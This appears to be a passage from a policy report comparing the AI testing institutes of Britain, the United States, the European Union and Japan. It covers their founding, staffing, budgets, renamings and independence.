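The United States plans to move its testers closer to the head of government, as Britain did. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Cairncross's office made the September request to delay the British institute's access to new models.

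The arguments about this move are much like those in Britain. According to ABC News, critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The critics have a stronger case in America because CAISSI had already stopped publishing before the move, whereas the British institute has kept publishing since its own.

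The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024, inside its digital policy department. The office had more than 125 staff by 2025, but many of them worked on regulation, research funding or encouraging companies to use AI, so the testing team was much smaller. Like Britain, the Commission has put safety and adoption in one organisation. The AI Act gives the office's main duties a legal basis, so a European leader could not change them by announcement alone. Any change would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

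Japan launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also works on cyber security and computing skills. The institute's early publications included guides to evaluating and red teaming AI systems. Akinai (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, reports that the institute held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart in October 2026. About 30 researchers and engineers from the two countries attended, and the Korean side presented its work on attacking models through images and other media as well as text. Sharing methods like this is useful but requires far less money and access than testing unreleased models.

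| | Britain | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding route | Taskforce, 2023 | Unit of NIST, November 2023 | Commission decision, January 2024 | Unit of a technology agency, February 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical | Very few; no permanent director | More than 125, on all its work | About 30 in 2025 |
| Budget | £66 million in 2025/26 | $10 million a year | €46.5 million at launch | Comes through its host agency |
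| Main output | More than 30 models tested; tools and research | Model tests; public reports stopped | Code of practice; enforcement of the AI Act | Guides to testing; joint workshops |
| Changes | New name in 2025; new office in 2026 | New names in 2025 and 2026; staff report to White House | Enforcement powers in August 2026 | Same name since launch |

All four bodies in the table belong to an international network that has also dropped "Safety" from its name. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the AI Security Institute lists ten members. Of the four bodies, only Japan's still has "Safety" in its title. Changes in political language therefore affected bodies with very different origins, and being part of a standards agency did not protect the American centre from them.

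The European office is the only one of the four whose main duties come from legislation, and it has gained powers instead of drifting from its purpose. This is some evidence that a founding law helps. But the office is also a regulator, and the Commission faces different political pressures from a single national government, so the law may not fully explain the result.

The comparison is much weaker evidence on whether starting as a taskforce made Britain's institute better. The institute has probably published more about frontier models than the other three, but it also started with £100 million, a prime minister who took a personal interest and an international summit to prepare for. NIST had none of these for its new centre. A fair test would need a standards agency with a similar budget and freedom to hire, and no government has tried that.

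The American centre has had more secure access to new models than its British counterpart on a small fraction of the budget, so access does not depend on money alone. The centre owes this advantage to the power of the US government, which is unrelated to whether an evaluation body began as a taskforce.
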